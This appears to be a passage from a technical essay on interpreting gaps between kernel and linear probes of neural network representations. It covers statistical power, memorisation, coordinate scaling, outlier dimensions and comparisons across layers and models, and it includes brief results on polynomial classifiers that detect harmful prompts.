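The most direct way to check a null result is to relabel the same examples using a known nonlinear rule on their features and test whether the kernel classifier can learn it. For instance, one can assign an example to class 1 if its coordinates along the two directions of greatest variance have the same sign. This is the XOR pattern again, so a linear classifier should score near 50% if the features are spread roughly symmetrically. If the kernel classifier scores well above 50% with the same number of training examples, it can learn rules of this kind from that much data. If it also scores near 50%, a zero gap on the real property does not rule out such a rule.

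Repeating the test with weaker directions, such as the 10th and 11th or the 100th and 101st, is useful because a kernel classifier that learns the rule in the strongest directions may miss it in weak ones. The point where it starts to fail shows how faint a nonlinear signal the experiment could have detected.

Another check is to train both classifiers on increasing numbers of examples. If the property is linear, the gap should stay near zero, or rise to zero from below as the kernel classifier's variance shrinks. If the kernel classifier had too little data to detect nonlinearity, a positive gap should appear once the number of examples approaches the square of the effective dimension. If the gap is still rising at the largest sample size, the check is inconclusive.

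When more data aren't available, one can reduce the number of features, for instance by keeping only the 20 directions of greatest variance in the training set. A quadratic rule then has 210 coefficients for squares and products, which a few hundred examples may be enough to estimate. But the gap then describes only the reduced features. If a network has bent a line into the parabola (x, x²) and the reduction discards the second coordinate, the reduced features show a gap of 25 points that the full representation did not have. A study that reduces the features therefore also has to report the linear classifier's score on the full set.

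Finally, a null result should come with the smallest gap that the test could have detected. If the two classifiers disagree about which examples they get right on a share q of n independent test examples, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of finding a true gap of about

2.8 · √(q/n).

With disagreement on 10% of examples, this is 9.9 points for 80 test examples, 2.8 points for 1,000 and 0.9 points for 10,000.

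## What a positive gap shows

When a kernel classifier clearly beats a linear one on new examples, a curved boundary predicts the labels better than the flat boundary the researcher fitted. The network may store the property nonlinearly, but there are three other possible explanations, and several can apply at once.

| Explanation of the gap | Check |
|---|---|
| The linear classifier fits poorly | Refit it with an exact or fully converged method |
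| The nonlinear probe memorises labels | Test it on words, speakers or subjects that never occur in training |
| The probe computes the property from simpler features that the network stores linearly | Find the simpler features and test whether they determine the label |
| The network stores the property nonlinearly | Rule out the others, find the shape of the boundary, then change the representation and measure the network's own output |

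### A poor linear fit

A transformer, the usual design for language models, contains feed-forward blocks that process each token's vector separately. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) measured how well a linear map can predict a block's output from its input. This differs from probing for a property, but the linear fit can go wrong in the same way.

In the second block of GPT-2, the best linear map, computed exactly by solving the least-squares equations, had an R² of 0.95. A linear layer trained for 3,000 steps of gradient descent reached only about 0.25 on the same block, which made the block look strongly nonlinear, but most of that apparent nonlinearity came from stopping the training too early.

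The cause was the spread of the inputs. Their condition number, the ratio of the variance in the strongest direction to that in the weakest, was about 3 × 10⁷. In a linear fit, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error along a direction of variance v by 1 − ηv, where η is the learning rate. Training becomes unstable if η is more than about twice the inverse of the largest variance. With η equal to that inverse, the share of the error that remains in the weakest direction after 3,000 steps is

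(1 − 1/(3 × 10⁷))^3000 ≈ 0.9999.

The weights in that direction have hardly moved. Whipp's linear layer needed about 50,000 steps to converge.

A positive gap may appear because the nonlinear model trains faster than the linear one. Whipp also fitted a layer that adds products of inputs to the linear map, and this layer came close to its final score within 3,000 steps. Comparing the two models at that point would have shown a gap of about 0.70 in R², but when both were fully fitted, the scores were 0.954 and 0.956.

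Rescaling the features to equal variance helps fit the linear baseline properly, as does running the solver until the loss stops falling. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so two runs from different starting weights should end with the same predictions. If they don't, at least one stopped too early. An RBF SVM provides another check, because it is nearly linear when gamma is small and C is large. If it beats the linear baseline even at those settings, the baseline is poorly fitted.

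An exact fit can also mislead if it optimises the wrong thing. Some studies use least-squares regression as a classifier: they fit a score of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, then choose the class with the highest score. Suppose three equally common classes, L, M and R, lie close to x = −2, 0 and +2. The fitted scores are approximately

L: 1/3 − x/4, M: 1/3, R: 1/3 + x/4.

On either side of zero, one of the outer classes scores higher than M, so the classifier almost never chooses M and gets about 67% right. Yet the linear scores −x − 1, 0 and x − 1 classify every point correctly, and logistic regression would find scores like these. A kernel classifier that got 100% would therefore show a gap of about 33 points over the first classifier, even though a better linear classifier also gets 100%.

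### Memorising and control tasks

Memorising helps a probe on a held-out test set only if something from the training examples recurs there, such as a word or a speaker. For instance, a probe for parts of speech could memorise that "table" is a noun without finding anything in the representation that marks nouns in general.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure a probe's ability to memorize. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A representation can identify the word, but because the label is random, the probe has to learn which label goes with which word from the training set. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of ELMo, an early language model, were not selective.

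*Model Internal Sleuthing* applied the method to 25 language models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. It trained probes at each layer on the vectors of target words in annotated English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish sentences. The probes predicted either a word's lemma (the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share) or its inflection (the grammatical form that "walked" and "jumped" share). The linear probe was a least-squares regression with a penalty on large weights, and the nonlinear probe was a small network with 64 hidden units.

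The linear probe could read inflection easily at every depth. In English, its accuracy was between 90% and 98% at each of the five depths reported for 20 models, and the network never improved on it by more than 2.5 points. Lemmas were harder to read linearly. The table gives the results for English lemmas in the middle layer of BERT-Base, with the control accuracy calculated from the other two numbers.

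| Probe | Accuracy on lemmas | Accuracy on control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 66.5% | 53.1% | 13.4 points |
| Small network | 80.8% | 73.9% | 6.9 points |

The network gained 14 points over the linear probe on the real task but 21 on the control task, so the gap is positive for accuracy and negative for selectivity. The other models gave similar results. In the middle layer, the network was more accurate than the linear probe in 18 of the 20 models and less selective in all 20. *Model Internal Sleuthing* suggests that the network's extra accuracy often comes from memorising.

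### Whether selectivity is a fair correction

Control accuracy depends on how well a probe can distinguish words, as well as how well it memorises their labels. If a network encodes word identity nonlinearly, a nonlinear probe will distinguish words better and improve on both tasks. Subtracting control accuracy to correct for memorisation then also removes some of the nonlinearity that the researcher wanted to measure.

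The problem is most severe when each lemma has only one form. Predicting the lemma then means identifying the word and outputting the fixed label memorised for it, as in the control task. Both probes would have a selectivity near zero, so the gap between them would also be near zero, however nonlinearly the network stored word identity.

Chinese comes close to this case because its words hardly inflect. At the depths reported in the first three-quarters of each model, the linear probe identified 73% to 98% of Chinese lemmas, but its selectivity stayed within 0.3 points of zero. In Turkish, where a word can take a great many forms, *Model Internal Sleuthing* found positive gaps in selectivity for several families of models. The number of forms does not fully explain the gaps, because French verbs also have many forms and the gaps for French lemmas were mostly negative.

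Another problem is that the control task measures how much a probe can memorise when nothing else will help, which may be far more than it memorises when the representation contains a usable signal. In the middle layer of BERT-Base, the linear probe's accuracy on English inflection was 97.7% and the network's was 98.3%. On the control task, their accuracies were 42.1% and 56.7%. The network's selectivity is therefore 14 points lower, but memorising can explain at most the 0.6 points by which it did better on the real task.

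A more direct check is to test the probe on words left out of its training data. For inflection, the researcher can train the probe on some verbs and test it on others, so that memorised pairings are useless. For lemmas, the researcher can train it on "walk" and "walks" and test whether it assigns "walked" to the same lemma. If the nonlinear probe keeps its advantage on new forms, memorising does not explain that advantage.

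### Two versions of one conclusion

The August 2025 version of *Model Internal Sleuthing* defined the gap as a difference in accuracy and interpreted its results as evidence of nonlinear storage. Its abstract says that models store lexical information linearly in early layers and "increasingly nonlinearly in later layers". The abstract of the version published in July 2026 no longer mentions nonlinearity. It says that lexical identity is prominent early but "increasingly weakens with depth".

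In the English results, the network's lead over the linear probe in lemma accuracy, averaged over the 20 models, was zero at the start, about 5 points a quarter of the way through the layers, 9 points in the middle and 6 points at three-quarters. At the last layer, the network was on average 8 points less accurate than the linear probe, and it was less accurate in 13 of the 20 models. For BERT-Base, however, the network's lead grew from 5 points at the start to 16 at three-quarters.

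The two probes also differ in ways unrelated to nonlinearity. The network passes its input through 64 hidden units before choosing among thousands of lemmas, whereas the linear probe has a separate weight for every pair of feature and lemma, so the network can't reproduce everything the linear probe can do. On the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the network identified 7.5% of lemmas, compared with 53.0% for the linear probe. The linear probe, however, was a regression onto scores of 0 and 1, which can overlook classes that lie between others, and this may explain some of the network's lead in the middle layers. Logistic regression would be a better linear baseline, and an RBF SVM with a full search over its settings would be a better nonlinear probe.

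### One planted nonlinear feature

A large gap can arise because the kernel classifier computes something that the network doesn't. If a network stores two features linearly, a kernel classifier can detect whether exactly one of them is present (XOR). The gap is then large, even though the network may never use that combination.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, provides a test with a known answer in its *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. BlueDot trained a network to predict eight yes-or-no features of short texts, such as whether a text mentions a food or is phrased as a question. At one layer, the network represents seven of the features linearly and one in a different way. Solvers have to find out which feature is the exception and how the network represents it.

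Comparing probes is enough to find the nonlinear feature, which is whether a text mentions a country. Logistic regression has an AUC of 0.487 on this feature, which is about chance, while a small neural network reaches 0.987. On each of the other seven features, both probes score at least 0.995 and differ by no more than 0.001.

The gap of 0.50 could arise even if the network does not store the country feature itself, because a nonlinear probe can compute combinations of features that the layer represents linearly. For example, the layer represents both "is a question" and "mentions a food" linearly, so a nonlinear probe should outperform a linear one by about the same amount at detecting when exactly one of these is true. Comparing the country labels with combinations of the other labels can rule out this explanation. Seven features form 21 pairs, and each pair can combine through "and",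 "or" or "exactly one". The best of these 63 combinations agrees with the country label on 51.2% of texts, which is no better than chance.

Combinations of three or more features could still explain the gap. A more general test would be to train a nonlinear classifier to predict the country label from the other seven labels alone. If that classifier scored at chance, no combination of those features could explain the gap.

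For most networks, nobody has a complete list of the simpler features, but researchers can still estimate how large a gap the probe's own computation would produce. They can combine pairs of linearly stored features in ways the network has no apparent use for, and measure the gap for each combination. If a property's gap is no larger than these, it is little evidence that the network stores the property nonlinearly.

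The puzzle also shows how to find the form of the nonlinearity. A quadratic probe gives each representation x the score

xᵀAx + w·x + b,

where A is a symmetric matrix of weights for the squares and products. On the eight directions of greatest variance, this probe predicts the country label with an AUC of 0.973, so a quadratic boundary is nearly enough. The eigenvectors of A are the directions along which the score curves, and the eigenvalues measure how strongly it does. One eigenvalue, −8.47, is more than three times as large in magnitude as the next. A single direction therefore accounts for most of the effect.

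That direction is close to the one for food, with a cosine similarity of 0.87. Along the food direction, texts that mention a food lie on one side and the rest on the other. Texts that mention a country lie near the middle, while texts without one lie further out on both sides. The square of a text's position along the food direction alone predicts the country label with an AUC of 0.976. The artificial example has the same arrangement, with class 1 at x = 0 and class 0 at −2 and +2.

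### Syntax and the RBF kernel

A gap is harder to interpret when nobody planted the property being tested. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) studies how BERT stores the grammatical structure of sentences. The paper starts from the structural probe, an existing linear method that transforms word vectors so that the squared distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's syntax tree. It then replaces the method's dot products with kernels, keeping the number of trained parameters the same.

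"A Non-Linear Structural Probe" compares a linear probe for syntax in BERT with a kernelized version that has the same number of parameters. With an RBF kernel and a penalty to limit overfitting, the kernelized probe did significantly better in all six languages tested. The paper concludes that BERT stores at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. A larger parameter count cannot explain the gain, but parameter count is only a rough guide to how much a probe can memorise or compute for itself.

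White and colleagues suggested that the RBF kernel works well because it resembles BERT's attention mechanism, which decides how much information each token takes from the others. The resemblance is visible if one expands the kernel for two vectors q and k:

exp(−gamma · ‖q − k‖²) = exp(2·gamma · q·k) · exp(−gamma · ‖q‖²) · exp(−gamma · ‖k‖²).

Attention weights each token in proportion to exp(q·k), apart from scaling. This equals the first factor above when the scaling matches, and the other two factors depend only on the vectors' lengths. White and colleagues offered this explanation as speculation. If it is right, the network can already read the nonlinear part of the code.

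### Large gaps from simple boundaries

The size of a gap does not reliably show how complicated the boundary is. Closs and Farina (2026) give an example in *Totally Positive Matrices and the Highest-Order Coefficients of the Characteristic Polynomial*. A matrix is totally positive if every square submatrix has a positive determinant. They tried to recognise such matrices from three coefficients of the characteristic polynomial, whose roots are the matrix's eigenvalues. These features come from a formula rather than a neural network, but the comparison of classifiers is the same.

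| Matrix size | Linear SVM | RBF SVM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 87.7% | 99.5% | 11.8 points |
| 10 × 10 | 83.7% | 99.6% | 15.9 points |
| 30 × 30 | 80.5% | 98.9% | 18.3 points |

A simple shape describes the positive class. The totally positive matrices sit in a compact region of the three-dimensional space, and the others are more widely scattered. Closs and Farina enclosed the region in an ellipsoid,

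(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ τ,

where μ is the mean of the totally positive points, Σ is their covariance matrix and τ sets the size. The ellipsoid contained all the totally positive matrices in the sample and left most of the others outside. A quadratic surface in three dimensions has only ten coefficients, so a gap of 18 points need not involve a complicated boundary.

A boundary far more intricate than an ellipsoid can also produce a small gap. Suppose points fill a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions, and the curve y = 0.1 · sin(20x) separates the classes. The line y = 0 crosses this curve 13 times but misclassifies only about 3% of the points, so a kernel classifier with enough data would show a gap of about 3 percentage points.

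### Adding one degree at a time

Polynomial features can show what kind of nonlinearity produces a gap. The researcher starts with a linear classifier, adds squares and pairwise products of the features, then adds products of three features, and records the held-out score at each step. If the score rises at degree 2 and then levels off, a quadratic decision boundary is enough.

For example, the gap was 25 points on the straight segment with four equal parts labelled A, B, A, B. Separating these labels takes three cuts. A quadratic classifier can make only two, so it does no better than a linear one, but a cubic classifier gets 100%. The gap comes entirely from degree 3, so a check with a quadratic kernel would not detect it.

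With thousands of features, a full polynomial has too many coefficients to fit. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, use a compact form for monitors that detect harmful prompts from a language model's representations. The score of their classifier at degree n is

w₀ + w·z + Σ (k = 2 to n) Σ (r = 1 to 64) λₖᵣ · (uₖᵣ·z)^k,

where z is the representation. Each term takes a weighted sum of the features and raises it to the power k. The classifier trains one degree at a time: it fits the linear part, freezes those weights, fits the quadratic part on top, and continues up to degree 5. Each new step therefore has to correct errors that the lower degrees left behind. It also means that someone who runs the monitor can stop at a low degree when a prompt is clearly harmless and compute the rest only for doubtful ones.

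Oldfield and colleagues trained it on WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training prompts, many of them written to get past safety measures. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, for the linear probe, a separate quadratic probe and the degree-5 classifier.

| Model | Validation: linear | Quadratic | Degree 5 | Test: linear | Quadratic | Degree 5 |
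|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.8 | 97.1 | 97.6 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.4 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.1 | 96.7 | 97.2 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 84.5 |

On the validation prompts, the quadratic probe achieved about three-quarters of the degree-5 classifier's gain for Qwen3 and Llama, about half for Gemma and a sixth for gpt-oss. So pairs of features seem to account for most of the nonlinearity in some models but not in others. These shares are approximate because the quadratic probe is trained separately and uses only a sum of squared projections, so it is not equivalent to the degree-5 classifier cut off at degree 2.

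The gains on the test prompts are less certain. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of the 1,725 test prompts, a comparison can reliably detect only differences in accuracy of about 1.5 points or more, and the largest gain in F1 from linear to degree 5 on these prompts was 1.35 points. For Qwen3, the gain shrank from 1.85 points on the validation prompts to 0.04 on the test prompts. The validation prompts are a random part of the training collection. Every classifier scored roughly 10 points lower on the test prompts, which suggests that they are different in kind. Some of what the higher-degree classifiers learned may therefore be specific to the training collection, which a random split would not reveal.

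A small average gap can also hide larger gaps in some categories. Oldfield and colleagues found that the polynomial classifier improved accuracy over a linear probe by up to 10% for some categories of harmful prompt.

Low-degree terms don't always help. Whipp took the exact linear fit for all 36 feed-forward blocks in three small language models and added 16 similarly compact quadratic terms. The linear fits had R² values from 0.22 to above 0.99, so some left much of the variance unexplained. Yet the quadratic terms raised R² by a median of less than 0.01 and by 0.13 at most. The improvement barely correlated with how much variance the linear fit had missed. The remaining variance must involve higher-degree terms, or more products than 16 terms could capture.

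### Whether the network uses the nonlinear code

A probe is not part of the network, so the network's later layers may ignore a nonlinear arrangement that the probe can read. In a transformer, they may also use attention to get the same information from the vectors of other tokens, where it may be stored linearly. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) removed properties from a language model's representations and measured how its predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on it.

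The puzzle network is a rare case in which the design shows whether later layers use nonlinearly encoded information. Its layers run in sequence, so everything the output depends on must pass through the 64 numbers of the layer being tested. The network predicts with more than 95% accuracy whether a text mentions a country, yet that layer has no useful linear signal for country mentions. The later layers must therefore decode this information nonlinearly.

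In other networks, researchers have to intervene by changing the representation, letting the network continue from there and measuring its output. The puzzle network illustrates the results to expect from a nonlinear code. If a text mentions a country and its representation lies near the middle of the food direction, pushing the representation far enough either way along that direction should lower the network's output for "country". The output for "food" should rise when the push is one way and fall when it is the other. If the network stored "country" linearly, opposite pushes would have opposite effects on the "country" output. The experiment also needs pushes of equal size in random directions for comparison, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a network.

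An intervention experiment has to measure the network's own behaviour. *Model Internal Sleuthing* added vectors to representations to change a word's inflection, and in most models this changed between 98% and 100% of a linear probe's predictions. The vectors came from differences between the average representations of the classes, which is the kind of difference a linear probe detects. The paper acknowledges that the experiment does not measure effects on what the models write.

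Researchers can also erase a property's linear component and check whether the network's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the network may get the property from a nonlinear remainder or from another token, or may not use it at all. Researchers can then disturb the nonlinear remainder as well. If only this second step changes the behaviour, and random changes of the same size do not, the network probably uses the nonlinear remainder.

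Whipp's experiments show that the size of a gap reveals little about its importance to the network. Whipp replaced whole feed-forward blocks with their best linear approximations and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In GPT-2's second block, where the linear map had an R² of 0.95, perplexity rose by about 1. In the first block of llama-160m, a small language model, the linear map fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.96, but perplexity rose by 76. Adding quadratic terms to that map improved its R² by only 0.002 but cut the rise in perplexity from 76 to 43.

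## Comparing layers and models

Researchers also use gaps to rank layers and models. Madarász and colleagues trained their light-curve network with representations of six sizes and chose the one with 64 numbers, partly because it had the smallest gap. Such a ranking is harder to justify than a conclusion about a single representation, because two representations can differ in many ways that affect the gap but are unrelated to how they store the property.

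| What differs | How it can change the gap |
|---|---|
| Width (number of features) | With more features, a hyperplane can separate more labellings |
| Effective dimension | When many directions share the variance, an RBF kernel acts almost linearly |
| Feature scale | Features with large values dominate the distances that the kernel uses |
| Sample size | The kernel classifier usually gains more from extra examples than the linear one |
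| Pooling | Averaging over tokens and taking the last token give different vectors from the same layer |
| Tuning | The same settings can suit one layer and not another |
| Linear accuracy | The kernel can gain only what the linear classifier gets wrong |

### Changing the coordinates

Feature scale is the least obvious of these, because it affects the two classifiers so differently. Suppose we replace every representation x with x′ = Mx, where M is an invertible matrix. This can rotate, stretch or shear the space, but it loses no information, because M⁻¹ recovers x. If a linear classifier on the old features has weights w, the weights w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw on the new ones give

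w′·x′ + b = w·x + b

for every input. The best linear classifier is therefore exactly as accurate as before. A fitted SVM may change a little, because it penalises large weights, but retuning C usually makes up for much of that.

An RBF classifier depends on distances, and these become

‖x′ − z′‖² = (x − z)ᵀ MᵀM (x − z).

Distances between points stay the same only if the linear map M is a rotation or a reflection. If M also scales all distances by the same factor, adjusting the RBF kernel's gamma compensates. Any other M stretches some directions more than others, which can change which points are close together, and no single gamma can undo this.

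Rescaling a hidden unit need not change a network's output. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. If we multiply one ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 100, its output becomes 100 times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 cancels the change. The original and rescaled networks compute the same function, but a kernel classifier trained on that layer can score differently on them.

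### Stretching an irrelevant feature

The artificial example with class 1 at x = 0 and class 0 at −2 and +2 shows how large the effect can be. We add a second feature, u, spread evenly between −10 and 10 and unrelated to the class, and draw 100 training examples. The best line still gets 75% right, about 25 points less than an RBF classifier with gamma = 0.25. The RBF classifier gets close to 100% because a typical test point has about 20 training points within a distance of 2 along u, enough to tell the three values of x apart.

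Now we multiply u by 100, so that it runs from −1,000 to 1,000. The best line still has 75% accuracy. But the nearest training point is now typically about 10 away along u, where the similarity is e⁻²⁵, or about 10⁻¹¹. Which training point is nearest depends almost entirely on u, so its class matches the test point's only about half the time, and the kernel classifier's accuracy falls to about 50%. The gap, kernel minus linear, has gone from about +25 points to about −25.

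Retuning gamma has limited benefit. Gamma must be 0.0001 for points 100 apart along u to have a similarity of 0.37. Points that differ by 2 in x then have a similarity of 0.9996, so the SVM needs a very large C to separate them, and a few mislabelled examples would probably spoil the result. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation solves the problem completely here, because it produces the same feature values with or without the stretch.

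### Outlier dimensions in language models

Some language models have outlier dimensions, which are coordinates whose values are far larger than the others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that the largest activations reached about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only about 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

The same layers of Qwen2.5 also had a very low effective dimension. A handful of principal components explained 90% or even 95% of their variance, and the number needed rose again only in the very last layers. GPT-2 and Pythia followed the same pattern, while BERT, Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2 compressed their representations more gradually. Probe accuracy remained high in the compressed layers. This is unsurprising for the linear probes, since they can give a small weight to an outlier and large weights to the other features.

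An RBF kernel has no such weights. Suppose a representation has 1,536 features, the width of Qwen2.5-1.5B, all with a mean of zero. One has a standard deviation of 1,000 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. The outlier then accounts for 99.8% of the variance, and the default gamma is about one millionth. The other 1,535 features add about 3,070 to the squared distance between two random points, which lowers their similarity by only 0.3%. The kernel classifier effectively has one feature, while the linear classifier can use all of them. The gap would probably be negative even if the network stored the property along a curve in the other features.

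An outlier coordinate that never varies adds nothing to the distances between points, but it makes the default gamma too small, because scikit-learn computes the variance over all the entries of the matrix together. If one coordinate always equals 8,000 and the others have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, the default gamma is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Two typical points then have a similarity of 0.99995. With C at 1, the SVM would assign almost every point to the larger class. Subtracting each coordinate's mean beforehand prevents this.

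Pooling can also make an outlier misleading. Suppose the value 8,000 occurs only on the first token of each text. Averaging over the tokens turns it into 400 for a text of 20 tokens and 200 for a text of 40, so the largest differences between the pooled vectors reflect text length.

### Standardising, whitening and projecting

Standardising gives every coordinate a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. It deals with outliers along a single coordinate, but not with a diagonal stretch. If we rotate the stretched example by 45 degrees, both coordinates have a standard deviation of about 408. Dividing both by 408 shrinks the data uniformly, so u still dominates x. Standardising also gives a nearly constant coordinate, which may contain only noise, the same weight as an informative one.

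Whitening rotates the features onto their principal components and then rescales each component to a variance of 1. For any invertible matrix M, the whitened versions of x and Mx differ only by a rotation or reflection. A gap measured on whitened features therefore doesn't depend on the coordinates a network uses.

Whitening gives all directions equal variance, which is when an RBF kernel needs the most data to learn anything nonlinear. It also fails when there are fewer examples than features. For example, a thousand training points in 4,096 dimensions span at most 999 dimensions, and whitening puts every point at the same distance, about 44.7, from every other. The similarities then contain no information about which examples are alike. Adding a constant to each variance before dividing avoids this problem, but makes the result depend somewhat on the original scale again.

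Projection keeps the same number of principal components, say 50, from every layer. This equalises the width and makes quadratic rules easier to learn. But the directions with the most variance may not be the ones that matter for the property. It might lie in the 5th component of one layer and the 60th of another. Fifty components may also account for nearly all the variance of one layer but only half that of another. It is best to standardise first, because an outlier dimension dominates the leading components.

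None of the three methods is neutral, so it is better to use more than one. For instance, one can standardise, project to 50 components, and run the comparison with and without whitening them. If the order of two layers changes, their ranking depends on how the components are scaled.

### A measure that does not depend on the coordinates

For the linear half of the comparison, there is a measure with a proof of invariance. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, consider a target class A and a set B of competing examples. They look at every half-space, meaning everything on one side of a hyperplane, that contains all of A, and find the one that lets in the fewest examples from B. The measure is

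s(A, B) = 1 − (fewest competing examples let in) / (number of target examples).

The measure s equals 1 if a hyperplane separates the two sets perfectly. Suppose one set has two points at x = 0 and the other has one point at −2 and one at +2. If the points at 0 are the target, any half-line that contains them also contains at least one of the outer points, so s = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If the outer points are the target, any half-line that contains both also contains the two at 0, so s = 0. The measure never exceeds the best linear accuracy on the same points, which is 0.75 here.

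Wei and colleagues prove that s stays the same under any map x → Mx + c in which M has full column rank, including maps into a wider space. As with linear classifiers, this is because every half-space before the map has a counterpart after it that contains the same examples. Standardising with fixed means and nonzero standard deviations is such a map, but rescaling each input by its own statistics is not.

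They checked the theorem on a vision transformer trained to recognise 200 classes of small photographs. Each of its feed-forward blocks first expands the representation with a linear map and then applies GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. They carried boundaries across the linear map in both directions, compared which examples fell on each side, and found that only 84 of 7.2 billion decisions changed.

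The measure also helps locate where separability improves. After 20 epochs of training, a search found perfect separating boundaries for only 6 classes before the GELU of the first block, but for 177 classes after it. From the third block on, it found them for 177 classes both before and after the GELU. The search can miss a boundary that exists, so the count of 6 may be too low.

The kernel-linear gap has no such guarantee. It can rise or fall across the linear expansion even though the best linear classifier does equally well on both sides. A useful check is to measure the gap just before and just after a full-rank linear map inside the network. The map loses no information, so it cannot change the kernel's ideal accuracy, and any change in the measured gap comes from the coordinates and how well the classifiers fit them.

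A single mislabelled target example deep among the competitors can greatly lower the directional measure, because the half-space has to include that example. The measure also describes only a fixed set of points and doesn't estimate accuracy on new ones. When there are more features than examples, it equals 1 for almost any labels.

### Random networks as a baseline

Wheeler and colleagues compared two network designs that give representations of the same width on particle tracks, a ResNet with 21.4 million parameters and a PointNet-style network with 83,840. They standardised the features and used C = 1 and the default rule for gamma throughout. They also ran the same comparison on networks with random weights, so the effect of training can be separated from that of the design.

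The table gives the linear SVM's accuracy and the gap in percentage points for two tasks. One sorts events from an oxygen experiment into three groups by number of tracks, and produced the 8-point gap described earlier. The trained networks had learned a simpler two-group version of this task. The other task distinguishes events with three tracks from events with four in a boron experiment.

| Task | Network | Random: linear | Random: gap | Trained: linear | Trained: gap |
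|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | ResNet | 60.1% | +6.4 | 70.1% | +8.1 |
| Oxygen | PointNet | 80.1% | +3.8 | 83.5% | +5.3 |
| Boron | ResNet | 52.1% | −0.2 | 62.7% | +6.2 |
| Boron | PointNet | 87.2% | +2.4 | 89.9% | +5.1 |

On the oxygen task, the trained ResNet appears to store the number of tracks more nonlinearly than the trained PointNet, mostly because of the networks' design rather than what they learned. The gap between the kernel and linear classifiers was already 2.6 points larger for the random ResNet than for the random PointNet, and training added similar amounts to each gap, 1.7 points for the ResNet and 1.5 for the PointNet. On the boron task, training added more to the ResNet's gap, but the random ResNet was close to chance with both classifiers, so its gap of about zero is a poor baseline.

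Even the difference between the trained networks on the oxygen task is uncertain. Across five runs, the ResNet's two scores had standard deviations of 2.7 and 2.6 points. If all the scores varied independently, the difference of 2.8 points between the two gaps would have a standard error of about 1.8. The true standard error may be smaller, because the two scores from one run probably rise and fall together. Calculating a gap for each run would show whether it is.

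Using the same settings everywhere can also leave some classifiers better tuned than others. For the random ResNet on the oxygen task, the gap was +6.4 points in accuracy but −2.3 in macro-F1. On the boron task, its RBF SVM was 51.9% accurate, barely above the 51.7% from always guessing the larger class, and its macro-F1 was almost 9 points below the linear SVM's. The RBF SVM had probably put most events into one class, as happens when C is too small for the chosen gamma. Searching over C and gamma might change these gaps considerably.

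Even at equal width, the networks differ in other ways. Wheeler and colleagues plotted the three strongest principal components for the oxygen events. The random ResNet placed most events in a compact region and a few far away, whereas the random PointNet spread them broadly. A few distant events can inflate the standard deviations used for standardising, which squeezes the other events together. The networks also differ in linear accuracy. Compared with the linear SVM, the kernel classifier made 32% fewer errors on the trained PointNet's representations and 27% fewer on the trained ResNet's.

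### Width and the variation between training runs

The light-curve study by Madarász and colleagues shows how the gap changes with width. They retrained their network at each width and used five-fold cross-validation to measure balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over 14 classes of variable source.

| Numbers per source | Gap | RBF SVM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4.2 | 61.4% | 57.2% |
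| 8 | +3.4 | 64.1% | 60.7% |
| 16 | +4.3 | 73.0% | 68.7% |
| 32 | +3.4 | 76.1% | 72.7% |
| 64 | +1.3 | 77.5% | 76.2% |
| 128 | +1.7 | 79.1% | 77.4% |

The paper interprets the rise in the gap between kernel and linear classifiers, from 1.3 points at size 64 to 1.7 at size 128, as a sign that the extra numbers encode nonlinear features. But another comparison in the same paper includes what appears to be the same 64-number design, with a gap of only 0.5 points. The two results for that design differ by 0.8 points, twice the difference between sizes 64 and 128, so the data do not support ranking the two sizes.

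The gaps at 32 numbers and below are at least 2.1 points larger than the gap at 64, so variation between runs is a less likely explanation. But they do not necessarily mean that the smaller networks bend their representations more. With 14 classes, the logistic regression has 910 weights and constants at size 64 but only 70 at size 4, so it has far fewer ways to place its flat boundaries, a limit the RBF SVM does not have. Projecting the 64-number representations onto 16 principal components could test this explanation. If the gap also rose to about 4 points there, width alone could explain the larger gaps.

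In the study, the gap varied much more between input types. A network that received only the brightness measurements had a gap of −2.2 points. One that received only the periodogram, which gives the strength of the variation at each period, had a gap of +10.5. With both inputs, the gap was +0.5. Madarász and colleagues conclude that combining the inputs turns a nonlinear arrangement into a linear one.

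That conclusion is better supported than the ranking by size, because 10 points is far more than the variation between runs and all three networks used the same sources. The training method also roughly controls feature scales by penalising coordinates with a standard deviation below 0.2 and discouraging correlations between them. But the linear classifier scored only 53.8% on the periodogram network, against 76.8% on the combined one, so the kernel classifier had more errors to correct. The brightness network's gap of −2.2 points suggests that the SVM's settings did not suit it, so its true gap may be closer to zero.

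### Why weak representations gain most

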